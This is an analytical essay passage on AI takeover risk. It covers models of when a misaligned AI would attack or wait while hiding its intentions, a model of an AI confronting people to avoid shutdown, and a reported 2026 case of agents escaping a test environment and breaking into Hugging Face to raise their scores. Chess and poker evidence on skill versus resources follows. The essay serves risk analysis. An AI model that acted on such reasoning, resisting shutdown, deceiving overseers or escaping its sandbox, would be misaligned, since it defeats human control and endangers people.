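On the fourth view, an AI that tried to take over might win or lose, and its chances would change from month to month. Its proponents ask how good the odds would have to be before an AI would try. They can be alarmed without believing that a superintelligence would be unbeatable. A 5 per cent chance of an AI killing everyone alive would amount to 400 million expected deaths, roughly five times as many as in the Second World War.

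Repeated attempts would add to the danger. Ten independent attempts, each with a 5 per cent chance of success, would give about a 40 per cent chance that at least one succeeds.

### Better than people, but not perfect

An AI could make many mistakes and still win. *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* argues that it would only have to be "slightly more consistently good at making decisions" than any combination of people opposing it. The essay's example is Dota 2, a computer game between teams of five. An average player has a rating of 2,000 to 2,500, and the best have about 14,000. The essay estimates that 1,500 extra points for one player raise a team's odds of winning from even to about 3 to 1. About eight such steps separate an average player from the best, and tripling the odds at each step gives 6,561 to 1.

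Eight steps is more than a slight lead, though, and a team with a one-step lead still loses a quarter of its games. A small advantage becomes decisive only if it has time to accumulate. An AI that started with a thousandth of humanity's resources would take about 58 years to draw level if its resources grew 1 per cent a month faster than humanity's, and about six years if they grew 10 per cent a month faster. A slightly better AI could therefore win a long contest if nobody interfered, but people would have decades to notice.

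### How good the odds must be

An AI doesn't need to be certain of winning before it acts, any more than a general or an entrepreneur does. Score a successful takeover as 1 for the AI, and a failed one, after which people shut it down, as 0. Let w be the value on this scale of not attacking now, whether the AI means to wait or to cooperate for good. If p is its chance of success, attacking is the better choice when

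p > w.

If working for people would give the AI an outcome halfway between defeat and victory, w is 0.5, and the AI needs better than even odds of success for an attempt to be worthwhile. If it expects people to delete it next week whatever it does, w is close to 0, and almost any chance of success is enough.

The threshold also depends on how much the AI values very large gains. Suppose it would control one unit of resources under human rule, a trillion units after a successful takeover and none after a failed one. If it values every unit equally, w is one in a trillion, and the AI would attempt a takeover even with a tiny chance of success. A risk-averse AI values each extra unit less than the one before. If value rises with the square root of resources, w is one in a million, and if it rises with the logarithm of one plus the resources, w is about 2.5 per cent. An AI that wants only to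 keep its one unit has nothing to gain from a takeover, unless it fears that people will take that unit away.

People could raise w by giving an AI more of what it wants, but this would deter some AIs much more than others. If they offered a thousand units, the logarithmic AI would need a 25 per cent chance of success before it attacked, while the AI that values every unit equally would still attack at odds of one in a billion.

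### Acting now or waiting

An AI that might win today may have a better chance later, if it can use the time to gain computers, money or skill. But people might replace it in the meantime, or retrain it so that it no longer has the same goals. If s is the risk of this each month, and pₙ is its chance of success after n months, then the overall chance of a plan to wait n months and attack is

(1 − s)ⁿ × pₙ.

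Suppose the chance of success starts at 30 per cent and can rise no higher than 90 per cent. The best time to attack depends on how quickly the chance rises and how likely people are to replace the AI:

| Months waited | Gains 10 points a month, 10% risk | Gains 10 points a month, 30% risk | Gains 30 points a month, 30% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% | **30.0%** | 30.0% |
| 1 | 36.0% | 28.0% | 42.0% |
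| 2 | 40.5% | 24.5% | **44.1%** |
| 3 | 43.7% | 20.6% | 30.9% |
| 6 | **47.8%** | 10.6% | 10.6% |
| 7 | 43.0% | 7.4% | 7.4% |

If the AI's chance of success rises slowly and the risk is 10 per cent, it does best to wait six months, which gives it an overall chance of about 48 per cent. If the risk is 30 per cent, it should act at once, although it will probably fail. If its chance of success rises three times as fast, it should wait two months even at the higher risk, which gives it an overall chance of 44 per cent.

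If another month would add g to the AI's chance of success, waiting that month is worthwhile when

s < g / (p + g).

If an AI has a 30 per cent chance of success and would gain 10 percentage points by waiting a month, it should wait as long as the monthly risk is below 25 per cent. As its chance of success rises, the same gain justifies less risk. An AI that expects a sudden jump may have to look more than one month ahead. If its chance of success would stay at 30 per cent for two months and reach 90 per cent in the third, waiting for the jump would give it a 31 per cent chance overall, even at a 30 per cent monthly risk.

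Of a hundred AIs that plan to wait six months when the risk of being replaced is 10 per cent a month, people would replace about 47 before they acted, about 48 would take over, and only five would try and fail. Of a hundred that attack at once because the monthly risk is 30 per cent, 30 would take over and 70 would fail. In this example, replacing AIs more often makes takeover less likely but failed attempts much more common, and some of those failures could be very destructive. The example leaves out the replacement AIs, which might be misaligned too.

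### A model of confrontation

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, works out when an AI would gain by making itself impossible to shut down. In the model, the AI earns a reward of 1 for each time step it runs. Under human control, it faces a fixed risk s of permanent shutdown per step. It can end that risk by confronting people, which carries a one-time penalty C. The AI values a reward one step later at a fraction δ of the same reward now, so a patient AI has a δ close to 1.

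Confrontation pays if C is below

C* = δ / (1 − δ) − 1 / (1 − δ(1 − s)).

The first term is the value of the rewards the AI would collect after taking control, starting from the next step. The second is what it expects to collect under human control before somebody shuts it down. If δ is 0.99 and s is 1 per cent, the terms are 99 and 50.25, so the AI would give up as much as 48.75 steps' worth of reward to be safe from shutdown. An AI with a δ of 0.9 that faces a 10 per cent risk would give up only 3.74. With a δ of 0.5, it wouldn't confront people even if the risk were 50 per cent and confrontation did it no harm, because it values future rewards too little.

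Saklakov concludes that a capable misaligned AI with a long time horizon will confront people by default. But Saklakov's model assumes that confrontation always succeeds. It also assumes that waiting brings no improvement, so the AI should act immediately or never. The timing example drops both assumptions, and in it a misaligned AI may wait for months.

Allowing for failure changes the result greatly. Suppose a failed attempt leads to shutdown and confrontation has no other downside. The AI with a δ of 0.99 and a 1 per cent shutdown risk then needs a chance of success above 50.25/99, or about 51 per cent. This threshold falls to about 9 per cent if the shutdown risk is 10 per cent, and rises to about 92 per cent if the risk is 0.1 per cent. These figures assume that the AI receives the same reward per step under human control as after a takeover. If control of the world would multiply its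 reward by ten, the 51 per cent threshold would fall to about 5 per cent.

Saklakov also considers how people would respond. If the AI would lose nothing by confronting them, and they know it, they should shut it down first, so no stable peace is possible. If it would lose by confronting them, both sides can do well by cooperating. This result requires each side to know the other's incentives, but Saklakov argues that checking an advanced AI's incentives may take more computation than anyone could manage. People who can't check may shut down a harmless AI or trust a dangerous one. Their fear can also make the AI more dangerous, because a higher risk of shutdown gives it more reason to strike.

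### Whether AIs would want power

An AI with a good chance of winning might still not want to take over. The usual reason to expect it to is that power helps with almost any goal. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tests this idea on agents with random goals. They choose whatever gives them the best expected result, and all we know in advance about their preferences is that they are not indifferent between all outcomes.

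Tarsney measures power by the range of lotteries an agent can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to every possible outcome. If one position offers every lottery that another does and others too, a random agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the position extends the range in every direction, as a large supply of money or computing power might, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will take at least a small risk to get it. By this measure, staying switched on usually gives an agent more power than being switched off, since a running agent can always choose to do nothing.

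Real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, and then it may be impossible to say which option gives more power. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One position lets an agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 25 per cent, leaving the rest equally likely. An agent that would be happy with any outcome but one should choose the first position, which guarantees it a good result. An agent that wants only one outcome should choose the second, which gives it a 25 per cent chance of success instead of 11 per cent. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power could predict the choices of both kinds of agent.

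The problem mostly disappears for an agent that could gain almost absolute power, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Most agents would want such power unless they already had very good prospects without it or would have to sacrifice a great deal in the attempt. In a world where many powerful actors check one another, as they do now, Tarsney thinks the general usefulness of power may not help much in predicting what an AI will do. A prediction that AIs will try to take over therefore depends partly on whether one could gain something like a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for complete dominance.

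Tarsney leaves open how likely a random agent would be to seek power if it had a limited chance of success and faced severe consequences for failure. Under the decision rule, if victory again scores 1 and defeat 0, and w is equally likely to lie anywhere between them, the share of AIs willing to gamble on a given chance of success is equal to that chance. About one AI in a hundred would act on a 1 per cent chance, and three in ten on a 30 per cent chance. These are not forecasts, because developers don't pick an AI's goals at random. But if there were a thousand misaligned AIs with varied goals, a few might take a gamble that nearly all the others would refuse.

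### The case for premature attempts

In 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, asked *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios?* One example was an AI about as clever as a very clever politician that tries to take over the world but succeeds only in taking over North Korea. Kokotajlo thought this unlikely, because the range of ability between an AI too weak to frighten anyone and one "too smart to fail at takeover if it tried" seemed narrow. An AI within that range would probably recognise its position and wait.

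Kokotajlo allowed for one exception. An AI with little to gain from waiting might try to escape and conquer the world despite having only a 1 per cent chance of success, get part of the way and fail. He gave something like this a probability of about 5 per cent.

Titotal (2024) argues in *The Leeroy Jenkins principle* that early failures are much more likely, because if many AIs are plotting separately, the first to attack will tend to be one that badly overestimates its chances. Titotal names the argument after a video game player who charges at the monsters before the rest of the team is ready.

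In titotal's simulation, a thousand misaligned AIs each estimate how many years of preparation they need for an 80 per cent chance of victory. Their estimates average ten years, which is correct, with a standard deviation of two years, but the first attack most often comes after about 3.8 years. With ten AIs, the first attack most often comes after about 7.5 years and is still almost always too early. With three, there is about a one in eight chance that none of them underestimates the time needed.

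Titotal also simulated AIs released one after another over five years. Across these releases, the preparation time an AI needed fell from ten years to one, and the AIs estimated it more accurately. The median first attack came after 1.7 years, from an AI that had underestimated the preparation it needed by 7.6 years. The early, less able AIs had a head start on the later ones, which would have been less likely to attack too soon.

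The simulations treat each AI's error as independent, which makes early attacks more likely, but similar AIs may misjudge their chances in the same way. If half the variance in the thousand AIs' estimates came from an error they all shared, the average first attack would come after about 5.4 years instead of 3.5, which is still too early. If they were all exact copies with the same estimate, the first attack would be as likely to come late as early.

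An AI could also allow for its own overconfidence by preparing for longer than it thought necessary. But each of the thousand would have to add more than six years to its estimate for there to be an even chance that none attacked too soon. At a 10 per cent yearly risk of replacement, only about half would last that long. Titotal adds that a flawed AI might attack even if it knew its odds were a million to one, because some agents would value a tiny chance of ruling a galaxy more than anything people would let them have. Such an AI would need to have almost no aversion to risk, but only one would have to exist for this to happen.

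### The case for patience

The usual reply is that an AI capable of taking over could also judge its chances, and would behave well until they were good. Similarly, a bank clerk planning one large theft has good reason to keep perfect accounts until then. If AIs learn to deceive people and to estimate their own chances before they are able to take over, the first real attempt may well succeed. This could happen even if all these abilities improved gradually.

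Waiting makes sense for an AI only if the risk of being replaced or retrained is low compared with what it gains by waiting, or if its successors would share its goals closely enough to carry on for it. It also has to hide its intentions the whole time. Even then, it may gain nothing by waiting if another AI attacks first and puts everyone on guard. A group of AIs could agree to wait together, but titotal doubts that such an agreement would hold, since even rational members couldn't be sure that all the others were rational. People might also discover the plot through the messages the AIs send to organise it.

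Premature attempts are likely only if there are several misaligned AIs that don't all make the same errors, and at least one of them is overconfident or has little to lose. There must also be a period when AIs can do enough damage to frighten people but not enough to win. Titotal accepts that the argument fails if an AI goes from harmless to unstoppable too quickly. In another simulation, the preparation time needed for a takeover fell over 50 years from a hundred years to one year, and the first AI to attack was ready. The early AIs were overconfident, but even they expected a takeover to take so long that better AIs overtook them. When the preparation time started at 70 years instead, the first attack was again premature.

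One person who replied to Kokotajlo questioned whether an AI would either try to take over the world or do nothing alarming. They predicted many lesser failures, such as AI employees that embezzle money and AI soldiers that desert. People would gradually eliminate these failures, which could leave only the AIs that are both treacherous and patient. Removing AIs that misbehave early is therefore less reassuring than it seems, unless developers also correct whatever made them misbehave.

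### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 AI agents caused a serious incident, though they were not trying to take over. Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The models found a previously unknown flaw in a service for downloading approved programs and used it to break out of the test environment and reach the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold material related to the test, and then broke into its systems and took information that improved their scores.

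According to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, more than a thousand agents coordinated to escape and attacked Hugging Face for several days without anyone at OpenAI noticing. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discusses reward hacking (cheating to earn a high score) and difficult tasks "without a safe exit".

The attack shows that AIs can be capable enough to frighten people without being close to taking over. It is weaker evidence about whether an AI that wanted power would wait. An agent that cares only about its score on the current task has no reason to be patient, because the task will soon end. An agent with plans for the next decade might have stayed inside the test environment and alarmed nobody.

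In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, published in Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". Cotra helped to investigate the agents' behaviour for the research groups METR and Redwood Research.

### Whether a warning would be enough

People can learn from a failed attempt only if they hear about it. Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew whose models were responsible, and OpenAI came forward five days after Hugging Face made the attack public. Booth explains that no law required OpenAI to come forward. California and New York require large AI companies to report critical safety incidents, but only those that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. An OpenAI employee told Booth that related incidents had been happening inside the company for a while.

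Titotal expects people to react strongly once an AI has deliberately killed someone. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed about 3,000 people and changed airport security for decades, and the Chernobyl accident held back nuclear power despite a fairly low death toll. Yudkowsky is less hopeful. In a remark quoted in the discussion of *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, he complains that many Americans responded to Covid-19 by turning against vaccines.

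*Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026) sets out the conditions a warning shot would have to meet to change policy. It would have to come early enough, be sudden and surprising, and lead people to blame AI and want to restrain its development. According to the paper, a pandemic probably would not meet these conditions, even if someone had used AI to design the virus. Investigators might never prove where the virus came from, and governments might want more AI to help develop vaccines. A cyberattack on a power grid would be easier to trace to AI, but it too could lead governments to buy AI for defence. The paper concludes that there may never be a warning shot that leads to an adequate response.

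A failed takeover would be harder to blame on something else, but it could set off more attempts. Titotal points out that other misaligned AIs, expecting a crackdown, might attack while they still could. In the decision rule, the expected crackdown lowers w, so an AI that had been waiting for a 90 per cent chance of success might act on a 20 per cent chance. Defenders who expected this would try to find and contain the other AIs before announcing their plans.

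## How large a disadvantage skill can overcome: chess at odds

Chess offers the best measurements of how far skill can make up for a lack of resources. Players can remove pieces from the stronger player's starting position and count how often that player still wins. In the notation p(c, r), this keeps the capability gap c fixed and lowers resources r one piece at a time.

### An amateur against Stockfish

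Titotal, who is rated about 1100 and won nine games in ten against Stockfish without its queen, also tried smaller handicaps. They played on Lichess, with Stockfish at the site's highest level and given one second to think per move. Without its two bishops, Stockfish won about half the games, though titotal describes only four. Against Stockfish without a rook, titotal lost about 20 games before drawing one and needed about 30 more to get a win, a win rate of about 2 per cent. When only a knight was missing, Stockfish won every game.

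Titotal tried to avoid big mistakes and exchange pieces at every opportunity. By the usual count, in which a pawn is worth 1 and a queen 9, a player who is a queen ahead starts with 39 points against 30, a lead of 30 per cent. Once all the bishops and knights have been exchanged, the lead grows to 50 per cent, at 27 points against 18, and Stockfish has fewer pieces to set traps with.

An extra rook was harder to use because it starts in a corner and usually comes into play late. Until then titotal was in effect playing Stockfish on equal terms, and often lost the lead before the rook could help. In one game titotal was well ahead, spotted a trap that threatened a rook, and moved the rook into a different trap.

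Titotal concluded that no amount of intelligence can overcome a large enough imbalance of resources. That is true in chess, but the experiment was a poor guide to how large the imbalance must be, because Stockfish was not designed to play without a queen.

### An engine that expects perfect replies

Stockfish looks for the move that works best against the strongest reply. This can be a bad policy in a lost position, where it can avoid defeat only if its opponent makes a mistake.

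In the discussion of *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match* (Kaufman, 2024), Uri Blass, who organises matches at odds, describes a position from a game by the early chess program Kaissa. The losing side can either give away a rook or make a king move that allows a forced checkmate. Ordinary engines give away the rook because that postpones defeat. The king move offers a better chance of survival, because even a strong opponent might overlook the checkmate, while any opponent will take a free rook.

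Titotal suspected that, with a rook missing, a grandmaster (a holder of the highest title in chess) might do better against an amateur than Stockfish would, because a grandmaster could choose positions that the amateur would find difficult.

### Training an engine to expect mistakes

Volunteers have since adapted another engine, Leela Chess Zero (Lc0), to play with missing pieces. Leela uses a neural network to judge positions and suggest moves. It originally learned by playing against itself with a full set of pieces.

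The first change was a setting called contempt, which makes Leela play as if its opponent were weaker. In November 2023 Lc0 (2023) invited people on Lichess to play a version that used this setting and started without a knight. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler found that, in one month of games without its queenside knight, Leela scored about 92 per cent against opponents with an average rating of 2389.

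Contempt was not enough when more pieces were missing. Lc0's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) reports that the quality of play fell quickly as the handicap grew. The network seemed to "hallucinate" missing bishops back onto the board, and neglected the pawn weaknesses caused by their absence.

The developers next trained networks for odds games. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes the method for knight odds. The developers had Leela play without a knight against an engine that imitated strong human players, then used these games to adjust an existing network. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the odds bots on his home computers, says in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that each network took between 100,000 and 500,000 games to train, and that starting from scratch would have taken millions.

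In these training games, Leela always plays the same colour and the imitation human plays the other. Kolby McGowan, who generated many of the games, explains that the network therefore learns how to play one side with a handicap and how people play the other side. It can then look for moves that people are likely to answer badly.

The new network beat the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman at knight odds with 14 wins, 2 draws and 2 losses. Each side had 15 minutes plus 10 seconds a move. Komodo Dragon had the best earlier results by an engine under such conditions, with 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses in three matches against grandmasters.

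### When thinking longer makes an engine worse

Giving Leela more time to search improved its play at odds up to a point, then made it worse. Joshi (2025) explains why and offers a remedy in *Search-contempt*.

Leela looks ahead by building a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time. The longer an ordinary search runs, the more it concentrates on the best moves it has found for each side, so the imagined opponent gets stronger. Once the search finds the answer to one of Leela's traps, the imagined opponent plays that answer, and Leela rejects the trap.

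Joshi's method searches normally for Leela's own moves but limits how much the imagined opponent can learn. At each position where the opponent is to move, it counts how the first N visits divide among the possible replies. From then on it keeps those proportions fixed:

P(a) = N(a) / N,

where P(a) is the probability with which the search tries reply a, and N(a) is the number of the first N visits that went to it.

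Suppose Leela considers a trap to which the opponent has two replies, a natural-looking one that loses and another that wins. In the first ten visits, the search tries the natural-looking reply seven times. An ordinary search would soon discover the refutation and rate Leela's chances close to zero. With these proportions frozen, Leela's search keeps assuming the opponent will fall into the trap 70 per cent of the time. Leela will therefore set the trap if its safest move offers only a 20 per cent chance of winning.

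Joshi tested both methods without a queen against the same fixed opponent:

| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with Joshi's method |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

The amount of search is the same in both columns, so the gap between them comes from the assumption about the opponent. Leela's odds bots gained about 150 rating points against people online after the developers adopted the method in February 2025.

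The developers have kept improving Leela. They now mix ordinary search with frozen search, because Leela blunders when its search models the opponent as too weak. They also let Leela search further once its position is no longer lost. Kaufman, in *LeelaPieceOdds upgraded*, estimates that a network introduced in July 2025 added about 100 points with several pieces missing. A larger network for queen odds added about 50 more in tests that December. McGowan says that the search still eventually finds the refutations of its own tricks, so there is probably more to gain.

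### How Leela plays a lost position

Leela avoids exchanges, whereas titotal sought them. Lichess' *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* shows Leela retreating a knight to a worse square to prevent an exchange. Leela also chooses unusual pawn arrangements that people have little experience with. An opponent as strong as Leela would probably punish these moves.

Some of the odds bots' advantage would hold against any opponent. Kaufman (2025) points out in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that being behind by 9 to 8 is better than being behind by 5 to 4. In the developers' tests against programs trained on human games, the odds bots did far better than any normal engine. Kaufman expects them to do better against traditional engines too, though by less. So Stockfish's weaknesses in titotal's experiment were that it had no model of human mistakes and was inexperienced at playing with fewer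 pieces.

### Fast games against the best players

Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's strongest players at fast chess, has played three matches against Leela. The first, at queen odds, ended in a draw. It was played as bullet chess, in which each player has only a minute or two for the whole game. The other two were blitz matches, with three minutes per player plus two seconds a move.

*Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (Kaufman, 2025) describes a match between Nakamura and a chess engine that started each game without one of its knights. Nakamura won the first game, then lost 13 of the remaining 15 and drew two. He still did better than earlier opponents from the world's top 50, who had scored 4 per cent in 80 games against the same version of the engine, without a win.

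At rook odds Nakamura won two games, drew five and lost seven, although he also moved first in eight of the fourteen. Kaufman writes that he had expected the larger handicap to help Nakamura more. Leela ran on a faster graphics card in this match, which Kaufman thinks made only a modest difference.

In March 2026 the developers tried a larger handicap, in which Leela started without its queen and its opponent started without a knight. They offered $300 to the first strong titled player to outscore Leela over 30 consecutive blitz games. Lc0's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela scored more than 86 per cent over the first 300 games, played with three minutes for the whole game, so the organisers added a second per move.

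Grandmasters, international masters (the next title down) and one other strong player then played more than 400 games at the slower pace. Only the grandmaster Jeffery Xiong beat Leela overall, by 20 to 14, after losing the first day. The runner-up, Felix Xie, lost by 25 to 32, and everyone else scored about 30 per cent or less. Xiong's margin is small enough that, ignoring draws, a player evenly matched with Leela would do at least as well over 34 games about one time in five.

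Xiong said that earlier practice against Leela at full queen odds had helped. Beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average, so the extra second per move made a real difference. The developers then offered the same prize for an overall winning score, including at least ten wins, against Leela without its two knights. They expected that winning the prize would again take one of the world's best blitz players, although the international master Kacper Drozdowski had already beaten that version convincingly in slightly slower test games.

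### The Jerusalem match

Blitz leaves people little time to find the right plan. In a stricter test on 29 November 2025, 19 players faced Leela at a chess club in Jerusalem. Each had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, the slow pace known as classical chess. Wins and draws earned prize money, and playing together at the club made cheating hard. Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to a dozen games at once on one home computer.

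Lc0's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports 31 games at rook odds, of which Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. Its opponents' average rating was 2166, so its score of 71 per cent corresponds to a rating of 2321, comparable to a master's. Against the nine titled players, its results corresponded to a rating of 2417.

With so few games, chance could easily have shifted the result by a hundred points in either direction. The ratings may also understate the players' real strength, because 12 of the 17 players at rook odds were aged 12 to 23, and young players often improve faster than their ratings. If so, Leela did better than the figures indicate.

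The developers also checked how closely the human players' moves matched Stockfish's judgement, using Lichess's accuracy scale, where 100 per cent is perfect. Nobody won with an accuracy below 97 per cent, and some players lost with 90 to 92 per cent. The threshold is partly a result of winning, because anyone who wins with an extra rook has made few serious mistakes. The losses are more informative, because they show that a player could make good moves for most of the game, go wrong once in a complicated position and never recover.

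Leela won more than half the games despite starting without a rook, a position that is in theory lost against good play. Before the match, most chess players would have said that an extra rook was enough for a master to beat any engine at this pace.

### What thinking time is worth

In blitz, the same bot had scored 39 wins, 11 draws and 9 losses at rook odds against grandmasters in the world's top 50. That is a performance rating of 2909, nearly 600 points higher than its 2321 in Jerusalem. Since Leela moved at blitz speed in both cases, most of the gap presumably reflects how much better people play when they have time to think.

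The estimate is rough because the two groups of opponents were very different, but another figure supports it. In the discussion of Nakamura's knight-odds match, Kaufman estimates that tripling a player's time is worth about 200 points. Over a 40-move game, the players in Jerusalem had about 110 minutes each, while a blitz player has a little over four. That is about 25 times as much time, or nearly three triplings, which again comes to about 600 points.

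Extra time therefore helped the humans more than a larger handicap would have. In blitz, Leela performed at about 2580 at queen-for-knight odds, only about 330 points lower than at rook odds.

Christopher Whittington, a chess programmer, argued that blitz games in the queen-for-knight challenge prove nothing, because people make silly oversights when they have to hurry. Kaufman (2026), in *Queen for Knight challenge*, agrees that the bot would perform several hundred rating points lower in long games, but adds that people also lose at these odds by being gradually outplayed, whereas a loss at full queen odds usually requires a fairly obvious blunder.

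### How large a handicap people need

Lc0's reports and Kaufman's posts give a rough idea of the rating a person needs for an even match:

| Leela's handicap | Rating needed in blitz | Rating needed in classical chess |
|---|---|---|
| Knight | Higher than any human's | About 2600 |
| Rook | About 2900 | About 2400 |
| Queen for knight | About 2600 | – |
| Two knights | – | About 2000 |
| Queen | About 2400 | – |

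At classical speed, a strong grandmaster is about equal to Leela playing without a knight, and an international master is about equal to it without a rook. The figure for two knights is the Lc0 project's guess for adult players, based on only five games. A player rated about 1800 might match Leela playing without a queen in a slow game, but this extrapolation assumes that thinking time makes the same difference at queen odds as at rook odds.

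The experiment by titotal understated what skill can do. Its result of nine wins in ten games against Stockfish without its queen implies, by the Elo formula, a rating of about 720 for the engine at those odds. Leela's blitz rating without its queen is about 2400. Even after subtracting 600 points for the effect of thinking time, Leela is more than 1,000 points stronger. Either engine would easily beat any human from an equal start, so nearly all of that gap must come from Leela's adaptation to playing at odds.

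Chess engines can overcome much larger handicaps than they could in 2023, but there is still a limit. The engine Leela can be played without its queen and both rooks, so that much weaker players have a chance.

### The price of a piece

Even within chess, a piece has no fixed value in rating points. At the end of 2024, Lc0's developers estimated that each point of material given up lowered Leela's strength by roughly 70 rating points, with a rook worth 4.6 points of material and a queen 9. By that estimate, giving up a queen instead of a rook should lower its strength by about 300 more rating points, but the later blitz figures suggest about 500. After Jerusalem, the developers lowered the starting values of the rook to about 4 and the queen to about 8, and kept the knight at 3. The small gap between knight and rook fits titotal's difficulty in bringing the extra rook into the game.

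The value of an extra piece also depends on who receives it. In a passage titotal quotes, Kaufman estimates that an extra knight makes up for a gap of about 1,000 rating points when the weaker player is an international master, about 600 when that player is rated 1800, and perhaps 50 when the player is an average eight-year-old. Beginners lose pieces so often that starting with one more hardly matters. Resources are worth more to a side that knows how to use them, so a group far less capable than its opponent may get little benefit from a large lead in resources.

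### Who plays, and when they stop

Most of the evidence comes from games that people chose to play online. By 6 December 2025, Leela's odds bots had played just over a million games, about 700,000 of them at queen odds. These games do not provide a random sample of players or of serious attempts to win.

A few enthusiasts account for a large share of some totals. Pablo Restrepo, an amateur who plays as Catecan, had played 3,421 games at queen odds by 7 May 2025 and 4,901 by 20 May. At more than a hundred games a day, he had little time to think carefully about each one. Another regular player reports winning around 20 per cent of about 1,400 games.

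Results also depend on when players decide to stop. Nakamura had planned to play three games at knight odds, but after losing two he kept playing to try for a second win. Kaufman thinks Nakamura resigned some games early because he had no use for a draw, and that he might have lost by 13 to 3 if he had fought for every half point. The grandmaster David Paravyan played well over a hundred blitz games at knight odds before winning one. Most players give up sooner, so their records show no wins even if they would eventually have won a game.

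Other biases make Leela look weaker than it is. Opponents can secretly use an engine, or learn the bot's habits, as Xiong did, while the bot does not adapt to them. The 31 rook-odds games in Jerusalem avoided many of these problems, so they are more informative than thousands of casual games. The developers supply most of the figures and have an interest in impressive results, but the individual games are public.

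### Playing for a draw

Leela often repeats moves when it is still far behind, which produces a draw. In the queen-for-knight challenge, players could draw fairly easily, but draws alone could not win the prize. In Jerusalem, weaker players tended to accept these draws while stronger ones played on.

Restrepo, who had a Lichess rating of about 2080, went further and aimed for draws from the start. He lost nine games and drew five in a 14-game blitz match at rook odds. In some of the draws he locked the pawns together so that neither side could break through, then moved his king back and forth until the game ended. One of these games lasted 125 moves.

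A draw is a poor result for a player who starts a rook ahead. For people facing a hostile AI, the equivalent of a draw might be a good result if it left the AI contained and unable to gain anything. But a draw ends a chess game, whereas people would have to keep the AI contained for as long as it ran, and it could use that time to look for a way out.

### From the board to the world

Titotal doesn't claim that a 30 per cent advantage in people or money would beat a misaligned AI, since secrets, shifting alliances and new technology all favour the more capable side. But an AI discovered early might face all the world's armies while still depending on people for electricity and computers, which would be a far greater handicap than a missing queen.

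Leela's improvement suggests that we may underestimate how large a disadvantage skill can overcome if we judge by a system that nobody has adapted to the task. An engine can play poorly without its queen and play very well from the same position a few years later. Similarly, a test in which an AI fails to escape from a restricted computer doesn't show what an equally capable AI could do after training on thousands of such attempts.

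That training would be harder to arrange for a takeover. Leela's developers had a huge supply of human games to imitate, and they could try a change, watch the bot lose and try again the next day. An AI would have plenty of data on how people write software or respond to emails, but none on how they respond to a serious takeover attempt. It could probably become very good at exploiting familiar kinds of mistakes, but it would have to guess about the rest.

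The effect of thinking time may carry over to an AI takeover attempt better than the value of any piece. People with two hours found good moves that people with four minutes missed. Developers have a similar advantage if they can suspend an AI's access for a week while they investigate something suspicious. But Leela has to wait while its opponent thinks, whereas an AI attacking computer networks could take many actions before anyone had understood the first.

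The players in these matches also had no help. Organisers try hard to prevent cheating because a player with an extra rook who copied an ordinary engine's moves would almost certainly beat Leela. This gives some support to the idea that people could defend themselves with AI of their own. The helping engine could be considerably weaker than Leela and still win with the extra rook, as long as it didn't fall for Leela's traps and was really on the player's side.

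## Superhuman play under chance, hidden information and targeted attack

Chess involves no chance or hidden information, even when one side starts without a piece, but a real conflict would involve both. Programs now beat the best human players at several games with these features, so we can see how much of a stronger player's advantage remains. An opponent who studies a program's flaws poses a different threat, and most of the evidence about it comes from the board game Go.

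### Poker

In heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, two players each hold two private cards, share up to five face-up ones and can bet up to all their chips. Brown and Sandholm explain in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* that the game is so hard for a program because the value of a bet depends on how often the player makes the same bet with other hands. If you always bluff, opponents will call you, and if you never bluff, they will fold whenever you have good cards. A program therefore has to plan how it would play other hands as well as the one it holds.

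Brown and Sandholm's program, Libratus, has three parts. The first plays a simplified version of the game against itself, treating similar hands and bet sizes as identical, and gradually shifts towards the actions that would have done better. This produces a blueprint for the whole game. The second part works out a finer strategy during each hand, usually from the third round of betting, and checks that it fits the blueprint. The third part computes replies to bets the opponents have made that the blueprint doesn't cover, so Libratus could repair gaps during a match as its opponents found them.

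In January 2017 Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four leading poker professionals. It won by 14.7 big blinds per hundred hands, where a big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets that open each hand. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) puts a strong professional's usual win rate at about 5. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that Libratus made aggressive "overbets" that top players did not use at the time.

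Luck can hide even an edge that large for a long time. A player with no edge would have had only about a 1 in 5,000 chance of doing so well, which implies that winnings varied from hand to hand with a standard deviation of about 14 big blinds. If μ is the average win per hand and σ is this standard deviation, then after n hands the expected winnings are nμ and luck shifts the total by about σ√n. The edge reaches twice the size of the luck after

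n = (2σ/μ)² hands.

That is about 36,000 hands for Libratus, or six days of the match, and more than 300,000 for a professional who wins 5 big blinds per hundred hands. By the same estimate, Libratus had only about a 54 per cent chance of being ahead after 100 hands, 63 per cent after 1,000 and 85 per cent after 10,000.

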